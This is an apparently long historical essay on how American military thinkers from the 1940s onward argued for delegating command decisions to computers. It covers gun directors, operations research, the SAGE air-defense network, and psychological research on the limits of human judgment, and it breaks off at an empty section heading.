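# Post-war American military thought on delegating command decisions to machines

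## What does it mean to delegate a command decision to a machine?

From the late 1940s, American officers, engineers and social scientists argued that war had become too fast, and produced too much information, for commanders to manage unaided. They proposed that computers take over part of the work of deciding. The armed forces spent heavily on the idea, first in air defense, then in nuclear warning, in Vietnam and in the artificial-intelligence programs of the 1980s. In 2025 and 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has been bringing AI into military headquarters, and its officials often give the same reasons.

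Delegating a command decision to a machine means letting it settle a question that a commander or staff officer would otherwise settle. Such decisions concern the direction of forces, a wider subject than the autonomous weapons that dominate public debate. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* for distinguishing between these systems, because an objection to a munition that picks its own target may not apply to software that briefs an officer.

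### Command and control

The U.S. Army distinguishes command from control in *Mission Command* (2019), though officers tend to say the two words as one. Command is a commander's lawful authority over subordinates and the responsibility that comes with it. A person, not a headquarters, exercises command. Control means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. It includes collecting reports, passing orders, and working out how fast a column can move and how much fuel it will burn. The Army considers command more of an art and control more of a science, since a staff can measure much of what control deals with.

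Military definitions of control differ. An older Pentagon definition described it as physical or psychological pressure applied so that a group would respond as directed. The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual *Command and Control* instead defines control as feedback, the information that flows back to the commander and shows the gap between the goal and the situation. The manual's notes cite *Cybernetics*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns.

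If control is measurement and correction, a machine can do much of it without affecting anyone's authority. The difficulty starts when a correction requires a choice. Under Army doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but stays responsible for the result. A captain who receives that authority becomes answerable as well. A computer cannot be held answerable, so delegating a decision to one takes judgment away from the commander without making anyone else share the responsibility.

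### One aircraft, four degrees of delegation

Suppose a coastal radar picks up an aircraft 120 miles out, flying toward a city at 400 miles an hour. It will arrive in 18 minutes, and nobody on duty has a flight plan for it.

On December 7, 1941, radar operators at Opana, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, tracked a large formation coming from the north and telephoned a warning. The officer who took the call assumed that these were American bombers due from California, but they were Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. The operators' plot, reproduced in DeGering's *Radar Contact*, was good, but the officer misjudged whose aircraft they had tracked, and a faster calculation would not have helped.

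**The machine calculates.** A computer takes successive radar positions, works out the aircraft's speed and heading, and shows where a fighter from a given base would meet it. An officer still has to identify the aircraft and decide whether to launch the fighter. The calculation has a right answer, but the data it starts from can be wrong. The Marine manual opens with a fictional battle in which a general's screen shows six hours of heavy enemy helicopter traffic. These are actually power lines blowing in the wind, which the general learns only because an intelligence sergeant's section has checked.

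**The machine recommends.** Software compares the track with known flights, labels it "probably hostile" and ranks the airfields that could send a fighter. This is decision support. The officer keeps the formal choice, but chooses from what the software shows. The hazards Wood and colleagues list include framing effects and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An officer with 18 minutes can telephone civilian air traffic control, but one with 90 seconds will probably take the top option on the list, which in practice leaves the decision to the software.

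**The machine decides within rules fixed in advance.** Suppose a commander orders the system to fire a missile at any aircraft that enters a closed zone, gives no identification signal and ignores two radio warnings. The machine decides only whether a particular aircraft meets those conditions. Armed forces do much the same with people, through drills that soldiers practice until they can perform them without thinking. The commander made the decision weeks earlier and about aircraft in general, so an airliner with a dead radio could meet every condition.

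**The machine decides in a situation nobody foresaw.** The aircraft turns away and sends a distress call, and a second group of tracks appears behind it at low altitude. No rule covers this, so the machine would have to work from a purpose, such as protecting the city without starting a war, and weigh the two parts of that purpose against each other. In 1996 the U.S. Marine Corps reserved this kind of work, devising tactics and strategy, for skilled and experienced people. Writers on AI now discuss giving some of it to machines. An article in Military Strategy Magazine calls staff work "agentic" when machines make staff decisions on their own in pursuit of an objective.

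Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until someone approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless someone watching intervenes. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the action or can stop it. The missile rule above could run in any of these ways. We can infer little from the labels about how much thinking the person does, because an operator who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still in the loop. Authors also use the terms loosely. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observation and action while the decision itself still requires a human "on the loop", although that term strictly describes someone who supervises rather than decides.

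### Genius and staff work

Proposals to delegate command decisions conflicted with an old idea of generalship. In *On War*, unfinished at his death in 1831, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz estimated that uncertainty hides three-fourths of what a commander must act upon. To act despite it, a commander needs two qualities that Clausewitz included in what he called "genius". One is *coup d'oeil*, the quick discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long study. The other is resolution, by which he meant courage in the face of responsibility rather than danger. He thought that cleverness did not supply resolution, and he knew of many officers who had shown it in a junior rank but lost it in a higher one, where they could see the consequences of a wrong decision. A computer does not hesitate, but it shows no resolution in this sense because it has nothing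 to lose by being wrong.

King points out in *Command in the Twenty-First Century* that Clausewitz had Napoleon in mind. The Duke of Wellington rated Napoleon's presence on a battlefield as equal to 40,000 men. King thinks the core of this view still holds, but Tony Zinni, a retired Marine general whose book he discusses, believes organizations have become too complex for a single heroic leader to direct. Taylor (2023) explains in *Michael Taylor on John Keegan, Part II* that the heroic commander was one of several types in the historian John Keegan's scheme. The others were anti-heroic, un-heroic and falsely heroic, and Keegan sorted them all by their exposure to danger. The heroic ideal survives in *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that promotes military AI. It calls command the essential human task in war and counts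 genius and courage among the qualities people bring to it.

Armies stopped relying on genius long before they had computers. After Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers built up a general staff of trained officers who gathered information, drew up plans and wrote orders. Helmuth von Moltke, who led that staff later in the century, preferred general directives to detailed instructions because a commander on the spot often knew more than headquarters did. Under American regulations of 1905, too, an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". Simonetti and Tripodi write that between the world wars staffs became larger and more complex to process more information, while the commander moved farther from the fighting. American staffs divided the work among sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics.

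By 1945, then, a general's decision was often the last step in a long process carried out by other people. In the Marines' fictional battle, for example, a chief of staff offers her exhausted general the new operation order. He declines to read it and tells her that she knows his intent, so she initials it and has it sent. He has delegated the decision to someone who can guess what he would object to. Much of the work that computers later took over had been done by staff officers like her, not by generals.

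### Gun directors and operations research

The Second World War left two working examples of calculation in the service of military decisions. The first was the gun director, a computer that aimed anti-aircraft guns. A shell might need ten seconds to reach an aircraft, and in ten seconds an aircraft at 300 miles an hour covers 4,400 feet, so the gunner has to fire at empty air. In outline the director solved

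*future position = present position + velocity × time of flight*

with the complication that the time of flight itself depends on how far away the future position is. The machine had to find values that agreed with each other, and keep finding them as the aircraft moved. *1944 Automatic Gun Director* (2024) summarizes a wartime magazine's description of one such system. Operators held the aircraft in the cross hairs of two telescopes for a few seconds to give its location, speed and direction. The computer also took in wind, air pressure and the speed of the shell as it left the barrel, and the gun then pointed itself.

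Bell Labs' M9 director did especially well against the V-1, the German flying bomb, according to the Computer History Museum's *M9 Gun Director demonstration at Bell Labs*. *SCR 584 radar* reports that in the summer of 1944, guns on the English coast destroyed 17 percent of the V-1s that entered their zone in the first week and 74 percent in the last week of August, and that the number of shells per kill fell from 2,500 to 100. The improvement was not due to the director alone, because new radar and shells with proximity fuzes, which burst near the target, arrived as well. The V-1 also suited the director well. The equation assumes that the target keeps its course while the shell is in the air, and the pilotless bomb did. Gunners could easily recognize a V-1, and every one was hostile, so the question of whether a target was friend or enemy, which went wrong in Hawaii, hardly came up.

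Gun directors depended on feedback. A device measured the error between where the gun pointed and where it should point, and used that error to drive the motors until it disappeared. In *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell (1996) follows the people who did this work under the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that awarded the contracts. They included Wiener, who later warned about machines that outpace their operators, and Jay Forrester, who later led the design of the computer behind SAGE, the air-defense network of the 1950s. Mindell traces the large command systems of the nuclear era partly to this group's wartime experience.

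Operations research, the use of scientists to analyze military choices, was the other example. Early in 1942, Philip Morse, a physicist at MIT, organized a group for the US Navy to study the hunt for German submarines, as INFORMS's *Who Was Philip McCord Morse?* recounts. By June the group answered directly to the staff of Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's commander, which HistoryNet calls a stunning reversal of precedent. Morse had a good argument for using scientists. A fighter pilot might learn from combat, but a patrol aircraft's crew might attack only one submarine in the entire war, so no crew became experienced. Only someone who compared all the crews' reports could learn which tactics worked.

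The best-known result of this method came from British analysts in 1941. Aircrews had been setting depth charges to explode about 100 feet down because they expected a submarine to dive when it saw them coming. The analysts noticed that a submarine with time to go deep also had time to move, so the crew no longer knew where to drop the charges. Only attacks on submarines still near the surface were worth planning for, and a shallow setting would sink more of these submarines at no expense.

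Operations research in World War II commonly brought improvements by factors of 3 or 10, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*. That account is sympathetic, and such gains are easiest where nobody has measured anything before. The 1946 textbook by Morse and his colleague George Kimball defined the field as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions", which leaves the decision with the executive. According to INFORMS, Kimball came to think that people overestimated the discipline's purpose. *Creating the Capacity for Innovation* (Woods, 2011) shows that the Army accepted operations research as a source of knowledge about land warfare only after 1945. But *Managing Men and Machines* (Holden, 2016) finds that American officers already thought of war as a matter of quantities and technology after the First World War.

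Flying bombs and submarine patrols each posed a problem that recurred hundreds of times, and everyone could agree on what counted as success. Much of the later argument, however, concerned decisions that come up only once.

### The institutions

Six bodies recur in this history.

- **The US Air Force**, a separate service from 1947, had the task of stopping Soviet bombers and paid for much of the early research.
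- **RAND** began in 1946 as a research project for the Army Air Forces inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit institute in 1948.
- **Lincoln Laboratory**, which MIT founded in 1951 with military money, designed computerized air defense.
- **The System Development Corporation** split off from RAND in 1957 to write SAGE's programs and train its crews.
- **MITRE**, a non-profit company founded in 1958 with staff from Lincoln Laboratory, took over the engineering of such systems.
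- **ARPA**, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, dates from 1958 and is now called DARPA. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became the first head of its computer research program in 1962.

### Chronology, 1945–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The war ends, and the Navy keeps its operations research group. |
| 1946 | Project RAND begins. |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb. Morse becomes the first chief civilian of the Pentagon's new Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. |
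| 1951 | MIT founds Lincoln Laboratory. |
| 1958 | The first SAGE center starts work. |
| 1960 | Wiener publishes a warning about fast machines; Licklider publishes "Man-Computer Symbiosis". |
| 1967 | The United States starts planting sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and feeding their signals to computers in Thailand. |
| Mid-1970s | John Boyd, a retired Air Force colonel, begins his briefings on decision and conflict. |
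| 1979–80 | Computer faults and a misplaced training program produce false warnings of Soviet missile attack. |
| 1983 | DARPA starts the Strategic Computing program, which includes AI for battle management. |
| 1988 | The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistakes it for a fighter. |
| 1996 | The Marine Corps publishes *Command and Control*. |
| 2012 | The Pentagon issues its first directive on autonomy in weapons. |
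| 2017 | Project Maven begins applying machine learning to drone video. |
| 2022 | The Pentagon publishes a strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services. |
| 2024 | The American and Chinese presidents affirm that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| 2026 | A new Pentagon AI strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management. |

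## Why did the speed of air attack bring computers into air defense?

The gun directors of 1944 dealt with one nearby aircraft at a time. Continental defense posed the same problem on a larger scale. In the early 1950s the US Air Force concluded that people with telephones and grease pencils could no longer defend a continent against jet bombers. It paid for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computers that tracked aircraft and guided fighters to them. The case for SAGE was the first full version of the argument that war had become too fast for unaided commanders.

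### Twenty-four minutes

Suppose a radar detects a bomber 200 miles from a city, flying toward it at 500 miles an hour. The bomber will arrive in 24 minutes, covering more than 8 miles a minute. The longer people take to telephone reports and plot them by hand, the closer the bomber will be to the city when fighters meet it. If fighters at the city need five minutes to take off and then fly out at 600 miles an hour, an immediate order lets them meet the bomber about 86 miles away. A five-minute delay reduces that distance to 64 miles. A ten-minute delay reduces it to 41 miles, when the bomber is five minutes from its target and a fighter that misses is unlikely to get a second try.

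Near the end of the Second World War, the United States had more than 70 radar stations that worked by hand. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of SAGE's engineers, describes how operators watched for blips on a screen and telephoned neighboring stations about them. Other operators stood on scaffolding behind a large sheet of plexiglass and marked the aircraft on it in grease pencil. Stations also had to report to higher command. According to the Dupuy Institute, for example, information from a radar at North Truro, on Cape Cod, went by land line to a control center at Otis Air Force Base and from there to headquarters in Colorado.

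Reading out each aircraft's position and marking it on a board worked for a handful of aircraft. Suppose that each reading and marking takes ten seconds. With six aircraft on the board, no mark is more than about a minute old. With 50, a single team needs more than eight minutes to update them all, and by then each bomber has moved about 70 miles. More teams would shorten the cycle, but they would also have to agree on whether two nearby marks were two bombers or one bomber that two radars had reported.

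IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) calls the manual system "completely inadequate" against faster aircraft. IBM built the SAGE computers, so it had an interest in saying so, but estimates made before IBM joined the project were also pessimistic. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, a history written for Air Defense Command, reports claims from late 1950 that the radar network then under construction would stop no more than 5 to 30 percent of an attacking force.

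### Valley's committee and Forrester's computer

On September 3, 1949, an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with filter papers that carried fallout from the first Soviet atomic test. George Valley, an MIT physicist who sat on an Air Force advisory board, visited a radar station. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, he found equipment left over from the war and operators with minimal training. He wrote to the board's chairman in November, and by January 1950 he was leading a committee of eight scientists that met every week. Jacobs quotes the committee as calling the existing defenses "lame, purblind and idiot-like".

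The committee's main finding concerned altitude rather than speed. The curve of the earth hides a low-flying aircraft from radar until it is close. A Soviet bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude, then fly below the radar beams for only about the last tenth of its journey, with a clear path to almost every American city. The remedy was to place many short-range radars close together, but this greatly increased the operators' work. Around Cape Cod such radars later stood no more than 25 miles apart, a distance that a bomber at 500 miles an hour covers in three minutes. With 50 bombers in the air, operators would have to hand over about 17 aircraft a minute from one radar to the next without mixing them up. The committee therefore wanted to send all the radar data to a central computer.

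Valley telephoned several computer manufacturers, who dismissed him as a crackpot. Computers of the time solved mathematical problems and could take as long as they needed. Air defense needed a computer that worked in *real time*, finishing each calculation while the answer was still useful. MIT was already building one, Whirlwind, which Jay Forrester's group had begun for the Navy as the core of a flight simulator. The project was about to lose its sponsor because, Jacobs explains, it took up a large part of the budget of the Navy's mathematics branch.

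In September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test, Forrester's group had already argued in *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948) that only digital computers could process information fast enough for modern military operations. The group estimated that useful systems would take fifteen years and $2 billion to develop and try out, with at least as much again for production. The Soviet bomb therefore created demand for an idea that already existed. SAGE reached full deployment in 1963, fifteen years after the forecast, but the match is partly luck because the forecast covered military computing in general.

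In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts. A device converted the radar signal into digits, and a telephone line carried them to the Whirlwind computer, which displayed the result on its screen. In April 1951 Whirlwind directed its first live interception.

### Was it worth building?

Many Air Force officers thought a better defense would waste money. In the summer of 1952, a group of scientists at Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing Valley's plan, estimated that existing and planned defenses would destroy at best 20 percent of attacking bombers. They thought a line of warning radars across Canada, automatic communications and better weapons could raise this to 60 or 70 percent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that any defense able to stop 25 percent was highly capable. He pointed out that the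 Germans had lost only 6 to 8 percent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. He preferred to spend the money on America's own bombers, which could destroy Soviet airfields and deter an attack.

Vandenberg's comparison was weak, because losses of 8 percent wear down an air force that has to return night after night, while a nuclear attack might need only one raid. The scientists' figures were not much comfort either, since a defense that stopped 70 of 100 bombers would still let 30 through. A Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 settled the matter. That October the National Security Council approved improvements to air defense, including automation, at an expected cost of $20 billion over five years.

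Officers also disagreed about how far to centralize control. Lincoln Laboratory's design concentrated control of the battle in fewer than 10 centers. Air Defense Command, which would have to operate the new system, preferred a University of Michigan design that left control to roughly 25 local centers. The Michigan design also built on a British display system and was expected to produce results sooner. The Air Force dropped it in May 1953, and the general who announced the decision told Air Defense Command that he would not list the reasons.

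### The Cape Cod trials

Lincoln Laboratory first built a small version of the system in New England. A long-range radar stood at South Truro, near the tip of Cape Cod, and shorter-range radars filled the gaps beneath its beam. The first two gap fillers were SCR-584s, the type that had helped guns hit flying bombs in 1944. Telephone lines ran to Whirlwind in Cambridge, where Air Force operators sat at display consoles. By September 1953 the system could track 48 aircraft and control 10 interceptions at once. Whirlwind's original memory had failed every two hours on average, but the magnetic-core memory that Forrester's group installed that August ran for two weeks between failures. In one later test the computer sent steering commands straight to the autopilot of a B-26, and the pilot let the autopilot complete the interception.

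The harder tests began in November 1955. Over eight missions, 50 B-29 bombers made mock attacks on Boston and 62 interceptors went up to meet them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 successful interceptions, or 39 percent of the interceptors sent. Even if each one caught a different bomber, more than half of the bombers got through. The B-29s were propeller aircraft from World War II. During 1956 the Air Force sent B-47 jets, which were difficult to track because they flew close together and crossed, split and joined their paths.

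In the last series, in 1957, after work on the tracking and interception methods, nearly 100 percent of interceptions succeeded as long as their number stayed within the system's capacity. This is good evidence that a computer could steer fighters accurately, but much weaker evidence about how the system would perform in a mass raid, since an enemy with enough bombers would send more than it could handle.

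### One interception, step by step

A full SAGE direction center was a four-story building that housed two identical computers, one working and one in reserve, and more than 100 officers and airmen. The Boston sector, for example, stretched from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *SAGE*, a paper by three of the system's engineers, explain how a center divided the work. An interception went roughly like this:

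1. **Detection.** A radar picks up an aircraft, and equipment at the site sends the data to the center by telephone line. Nobody has to decide anything yet, although staff at the center supervise the incoming data and the filters that remove clutter.
2. **Tracking.** The computer puts the reports from all the radars onto one map and works out the aircraft's position and velocity. Operators can start a track by pointing a light gun at a blip, because people still recognized some patterns faster than the computer did.
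3. **Identification.** The computer supplies the flight plans of friendly aircraft. An officer decides whether this aircraft is one of them.
4. **Warning.** The computer passes the track to air bases, missile batteries, headquarters and neighboring centers.
5. **Commitment.** The computer displays which weapons are ready and where a fighter could meet the bomber. Officers decide whether to attack and what to send.
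6. **Guidance.** The computer keeps recalculating the fighter's course as the target moves. The new directions reach the fighter over a data link or from a controller with a radio, and the pilot makes the attack.
7. **Assessment.** The fighter reports the result, and officers decide whether to send another. If the bomber has flown into the next sector, the computer there continues the track.

Most of this is control in the Army's sense. People made the command decisions, which came at identification and commitment, and again if the first attack failed. But they depended heavily on the computer, which filtered what each operator saw and could force an urgent display onto the console. A second, smaller screen could show operators why the computer had rejected their input.

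SAGE also did not eliminate the kind of mistake that the officer in Hawaii had made in 1941. F. Wheeler Loomis, who directed the scientists reviewing Valley's plan, named identification as one of radar's intrinsic weaknesses when they reported in 1951. A computer could show an officer a flight plan within seconds, but if the plan was missing or wrong, the officer still had to guess.

### Why it was only semi-automatic

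Everett and colleagues gave practical reasons for keeping people in the system. Operators recognized certain patterns better than "any of our present computers", they could pass on information by telephone or radio, and the system needed them to make tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. The first reason would no longer hold once computers improved. The third might still hold, but the paper does not explain whether machines could not or should not make such judgments.

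J. C. R. Licklider took a less flattering view in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He wrote that semi-automatic systems "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal", and that their operators mainly did the jobs engineers had found infeasible to automate. The early plans partly support this. In 1947, air staff planners wanted a control system that could run without people. Valley and Forrester, summarizing their proposal in 1953, described radars and computers that would detect aircraft, track them and guide weapons to destroy them, but did not mention operators. Still, the Cape Cod system had consoles for Air Force personnel from the start, so the engineers cannot have expected to do without operators soon.

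The arrangement was workable because people made only the decisions that didn't have to be made every few seconds. An officer could take a minute to identify an aircraft, which would fly 8 miles in that time, but a computer that took a minute over each course correction would have sent the fighter to the wrong place. The radar line across northern Canada, which opened in 1957, also helped. Its planners expected it to give three to six hours' warning of bombers, whereas a missile would arrive about half an hour after launch. The argument from speed was therefore strongest for guiding the fighter and weakest for deciding whether the country was under attack.

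### Costs and weaknesses

Air Defense Command's first plan called for 46 direction centers at a cost of about $1.1 billion, with the first to open in January 1957, but the New York sector did not open until June 26, 1958. Software caused the largest single delay. Lincoln Laboratory admitted in June 1956 that the master program was almost a year late because the laboratory had too few programmers and too little time on the one prototype computer. By 1963, according to Jacobs, SAGE covered 23 sectors, 22 in the United States and one in Canada. Estimates of the total cost range from $8 billion to $12 billion, several times that of the Manhattan Project. The telephone bill especially startled Congress. The Air Force first estimated it at $200 million a year or more and later, after a bulk discount, at about $148 million.

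The system also could not follow as many aircraft as planned, although the need to follow many aircraft had been a main reason for using a computer. McMullen records that in late 1956 some Air Force officials wanted to slow the program because the first computers could handle only 100 tracks instead of the specified 400. Fixing this required a memory eight times as large, which the early centers would have to add later. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the combined air defense forces, still wanted SAGE as soon as possible because he thought even a degraded version was far better than the manual system.

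Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft units, had a more basic objection. The Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to individual Army batteries. Mickelsen replied in December 1955 that an enemy would probably jam SAGE's radars or disrupt its communications, and that batteries without control of their own weapons would then have no adequate way to divide up the targets. Partridge answered that two separate systems would waste weapons and money. Mickelsen was defending the Army's independence and its rival control system, Missile Master, but he had identified a real drawback of centralizing decisions. In a June 1956 compromise, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson gave SAGE control of all the weapons but required its orders to reach the Army's batteries through Missile Master.

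SAGE's buildings were another weak point because they stood above ground and could withstand only a modest blast. The Air Force canceled a plan for underground centers in March 1960. The large Sky Shield exercises of the early 1960s suggested that the defenders would have intercepted only about a quarter of the attacking bombers. Vandenberg had called that level highly capable in 1953, but it was far below the 60 or 70 percent that the scientists had hoped for.

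### Obsolete, and widely copied

Critics usually say that SAGE arrived too late. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, ten months before the New York sector opened, and SAGE could not defend against such missiles. By the time the whole network was running in 1963, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, had already warned in October 1952 that a highly automated system lay too far in the future, and recommended redirecting the work toward defense against ballistic missiles.

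The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the Soviet Union kept its bombers after missiles arrived, and SAGE remained the core of North American air defense into the 1980s. The Air Force also concluded from SAGE that computers belonged in headquarters. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen military "command and control systems" that the Air Force began developing in the late 1950s, most of them derived in some way from SAGE. It started on them before any exercise had shown how well a complete SAGE network would handle a large raid.

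## What did researchers think human decision-makers could not do?

In SAGE, people did the jobs that computers of the 1950s did badly. Psychologists wanted a more general account of which jobs those were, and some of them developed a second argument for delegation that did not depend on the speed of bombers. They thought a commander with plenty of time would still make mistakes, because people can attend to only a few things at once and tend to infer too little from the evidence.

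### Paul Fitts's list

In March 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University sent a research plan to the board that was developing America's future air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), they compared people with the machines of the day to decide which tasks each should do.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
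|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly |
| Recognizing patterns | Applying force smoothly and powerfully |
| Improvising | Repeating routine work without error |
| Storing much information for years and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Reasoning from cases to a new principle | Reasoning from fixed rules to a case |
| Exercising judgment | Doing many things at once |

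Some of these entries rested on measurements. For example, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took about 1.5 seconds after seeing their instruments to start correcting the aircraft. The group admitted that other entries were "little better than informed opinions".

The bottom row matters most for command. Fitts and colleagues compared a person doing hard mental work to a one-channel computer, which can work well on only one problem at a time, and saw no way around this except adding people. But they left judgment to humans, because an experienced controller can handle a new emergency by recalling similar ones.

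Engineers later turned the list into a rule for dividing work between people and machines, assigning each task to whichever does it better. The psychologists had been more careful, warning that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date, since sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to humans. The rule also assumes that work can be divided cleanly between people and machines. Identifying an aircraft at a SAGE center required both a search of flight plans, which the list counts as a machine strength, and judgment, which it counts as a human one.

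The group also advised against relying on a fully automatic system with a person standing by. People who watch a machine for long periods become bored and sometimes fall asleep. A controller would need to have been following the traffic for some time to take over in an emergency. The psychologists preferred to have machines check people and stop errors such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of sky. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that sponsored the work, noted in his foreword that others might dispute this.

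### How much could training change?

Experiments at RAND soon showed how much practice could change human ability, which a list of this kind treats as roughly fixed. In 1951 RAND opened a Systems Research Laboratory in Santa Monica to study how people and machines behave together, and the staff chose the crew of an air-defense center as its first subject. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, describes how the staff built a copy of the center at Tacoma, Washington, with mock radar screens and partial models of three warning stations. An IBM machine computed and printed the imaginary air traffic.

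The first crew, 28 college students, ran the center from February to June 1952. An Air Force crew followed in early 1953 and worked eight hours a day for about five weeks, while the researchers periodically made the problems harder. Both crews learned to cope with air traffic that Marzocco thought would have defeated them without the training. Two more military crews took part in 1954. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959) credits the ability of people in organizations to learn, and recommends designing systems that are flexible enough for a crew to find better ways of using what it has.

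The Air Force was impressed and asked RAND to turn the experiment into a training program. RAND's computer traced each imaginary flight through a two-hour exercise, and a projector-like device put the blips on a station's real radar screens. The whole crew learned the results immediately afterward. The equipment failed its first field test in 1954 and passed its second a year later. By then the Air Force had approved the program for 152 sites.

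These experiments are good evidence that a crew's performance on its first day is a poor guide to how well it can eventually perform. They are weaker evidence about how crews would perform in war, because the researchers wrote the practice problems. RAND also came to have a large stake in the program. The program's staff grew from fewer than six people in 1951 to more than 800 in 1956, as they took on SAGE as well. Computers did not make the training unnecessary. Marzocco notes that replacing manual air defense with SAGE required more people and more skill from each of them.

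### Herbert Simon and the good-enough decision

Allen Newell, a mathematician, was one of the laboratory's first four staff members. Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, met him there after arriving as a consultant in 1952. Both men noticed that the machine printing the radar pictures was arranging symbols rather than doing sums, and they later wrote some of the first artificial-intelligence programs.

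In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), Simon argued that nobody has the information, time or computing ability to know every option, foresee what each will lead to and pick the best. Economists commonly assumed that decision-makers did this. Simon argued that people instead search until they find an option that meets some standard, and then stop. He called this *satisficing*, and the general idea became known as *bounded rationality*.

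An officer who can send a fighter from any of 12 airfields, with any of 4 weapons, by any of 3 routes has 144 options for intercepting one bomber. For five bombers, each met by its own fighter, there are 144⁵ combinations, or more than 60 billion. The officer cannot examine them all, and sensibly takes the first plan that gets fighters there in time. This limit, called bounded rationality, is an argument for getting help from a computer, which can examine many more plans. But at ten bombers the number of combinations passes a billion trillion, and the computer must also leave most of them unexamined. Newell and Simon therefore gave their programs rules of thumb like the ones people use.

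In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon distinguished two kinds of decision, which he saw as the ends of a continuum. A *programmed* decision, such as when to reorder supplies, comes up repeatedly, and the organization has a procedure for it. A *nonprogrammed* decision is new, badly structured and important. One of his examples was Eisenhower's decision to launch the Normandy invasion, including the staff work that came before it. Organizations had handled programmed decisions by habit and clerical routine, and nonprogrammed ones by choosing experienced people and trusting their judgment. Simon thought that operations research and computers were already taking over programmed decisions, and that programs using rules of thumb would eventually handle nonprogrammed ones.

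*Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011) traces early artificial intelligence to this attempt to automate routine decisions in large organizations. Simon's public forecasts went much further. In 1958 he and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Kelly's *Artificial Intelligence* places him among the founders of the field who repeatedly made sweeping claims about its effect on society. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, and in 1985 people still made most nonprogrammed decisions. His forecasts were more accurate for programmed decisions, such as calculating interception courses, which SAGE already did.

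A decision is programmed if someone has written a procedure for it. A military staff can write a detailed procedure for an event that has never happened, so a war plan can make an unprecedented decision look routine.

### Two bags of poker chips

The psychologist Ward Edwards, at the University of Michigan, thought he had found a specific, measurable weakness in human judgment. His standard demonstration used two bags of poker chips, one with 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, the other with 70 percent blue and 30 percent red. The experimenter picked a bag by tossing a coin. A subject then drew 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw, and got 8 red and 4 blue. The subject had to estimate the probability that this was the mainly red bag.

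Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A red chip is 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely to come from the mainly red bag. A blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The odds start at 1 to 1, so after 12 draws they are

*(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1*

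which is a probability of 97 percent. Typical subjects said 70 to 80 percent. An answer of 70 percent would be right if red chips outnumbered blue by only one.

Edwards used the term *conservatism* for people's tendency to change their minds in the right direction but not far enough. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report for the Air Force, describes an experiment with bags of chips split 60 to 40 between two colors. When the chips drawn from a bag included 25 more of one color than the other, the probability that the bag held mostly that color was above 99.99 percent, but subjects put it between 80 and 90 percent. Rewards for accuracy reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

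Edwards suspected that people judged single pieces of evidence fairly well but went wrong when combining them. A study of nurses by Schneider (1965), which his report cites, supported this. The nurses judged how strongly each symptom pointed to one of two conditions, then gave their overall odds. Multiplying together their judgments of the individual symptoms produced much stronger odds than the ones they gave.

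### Judgment by people, arithmetic by machine

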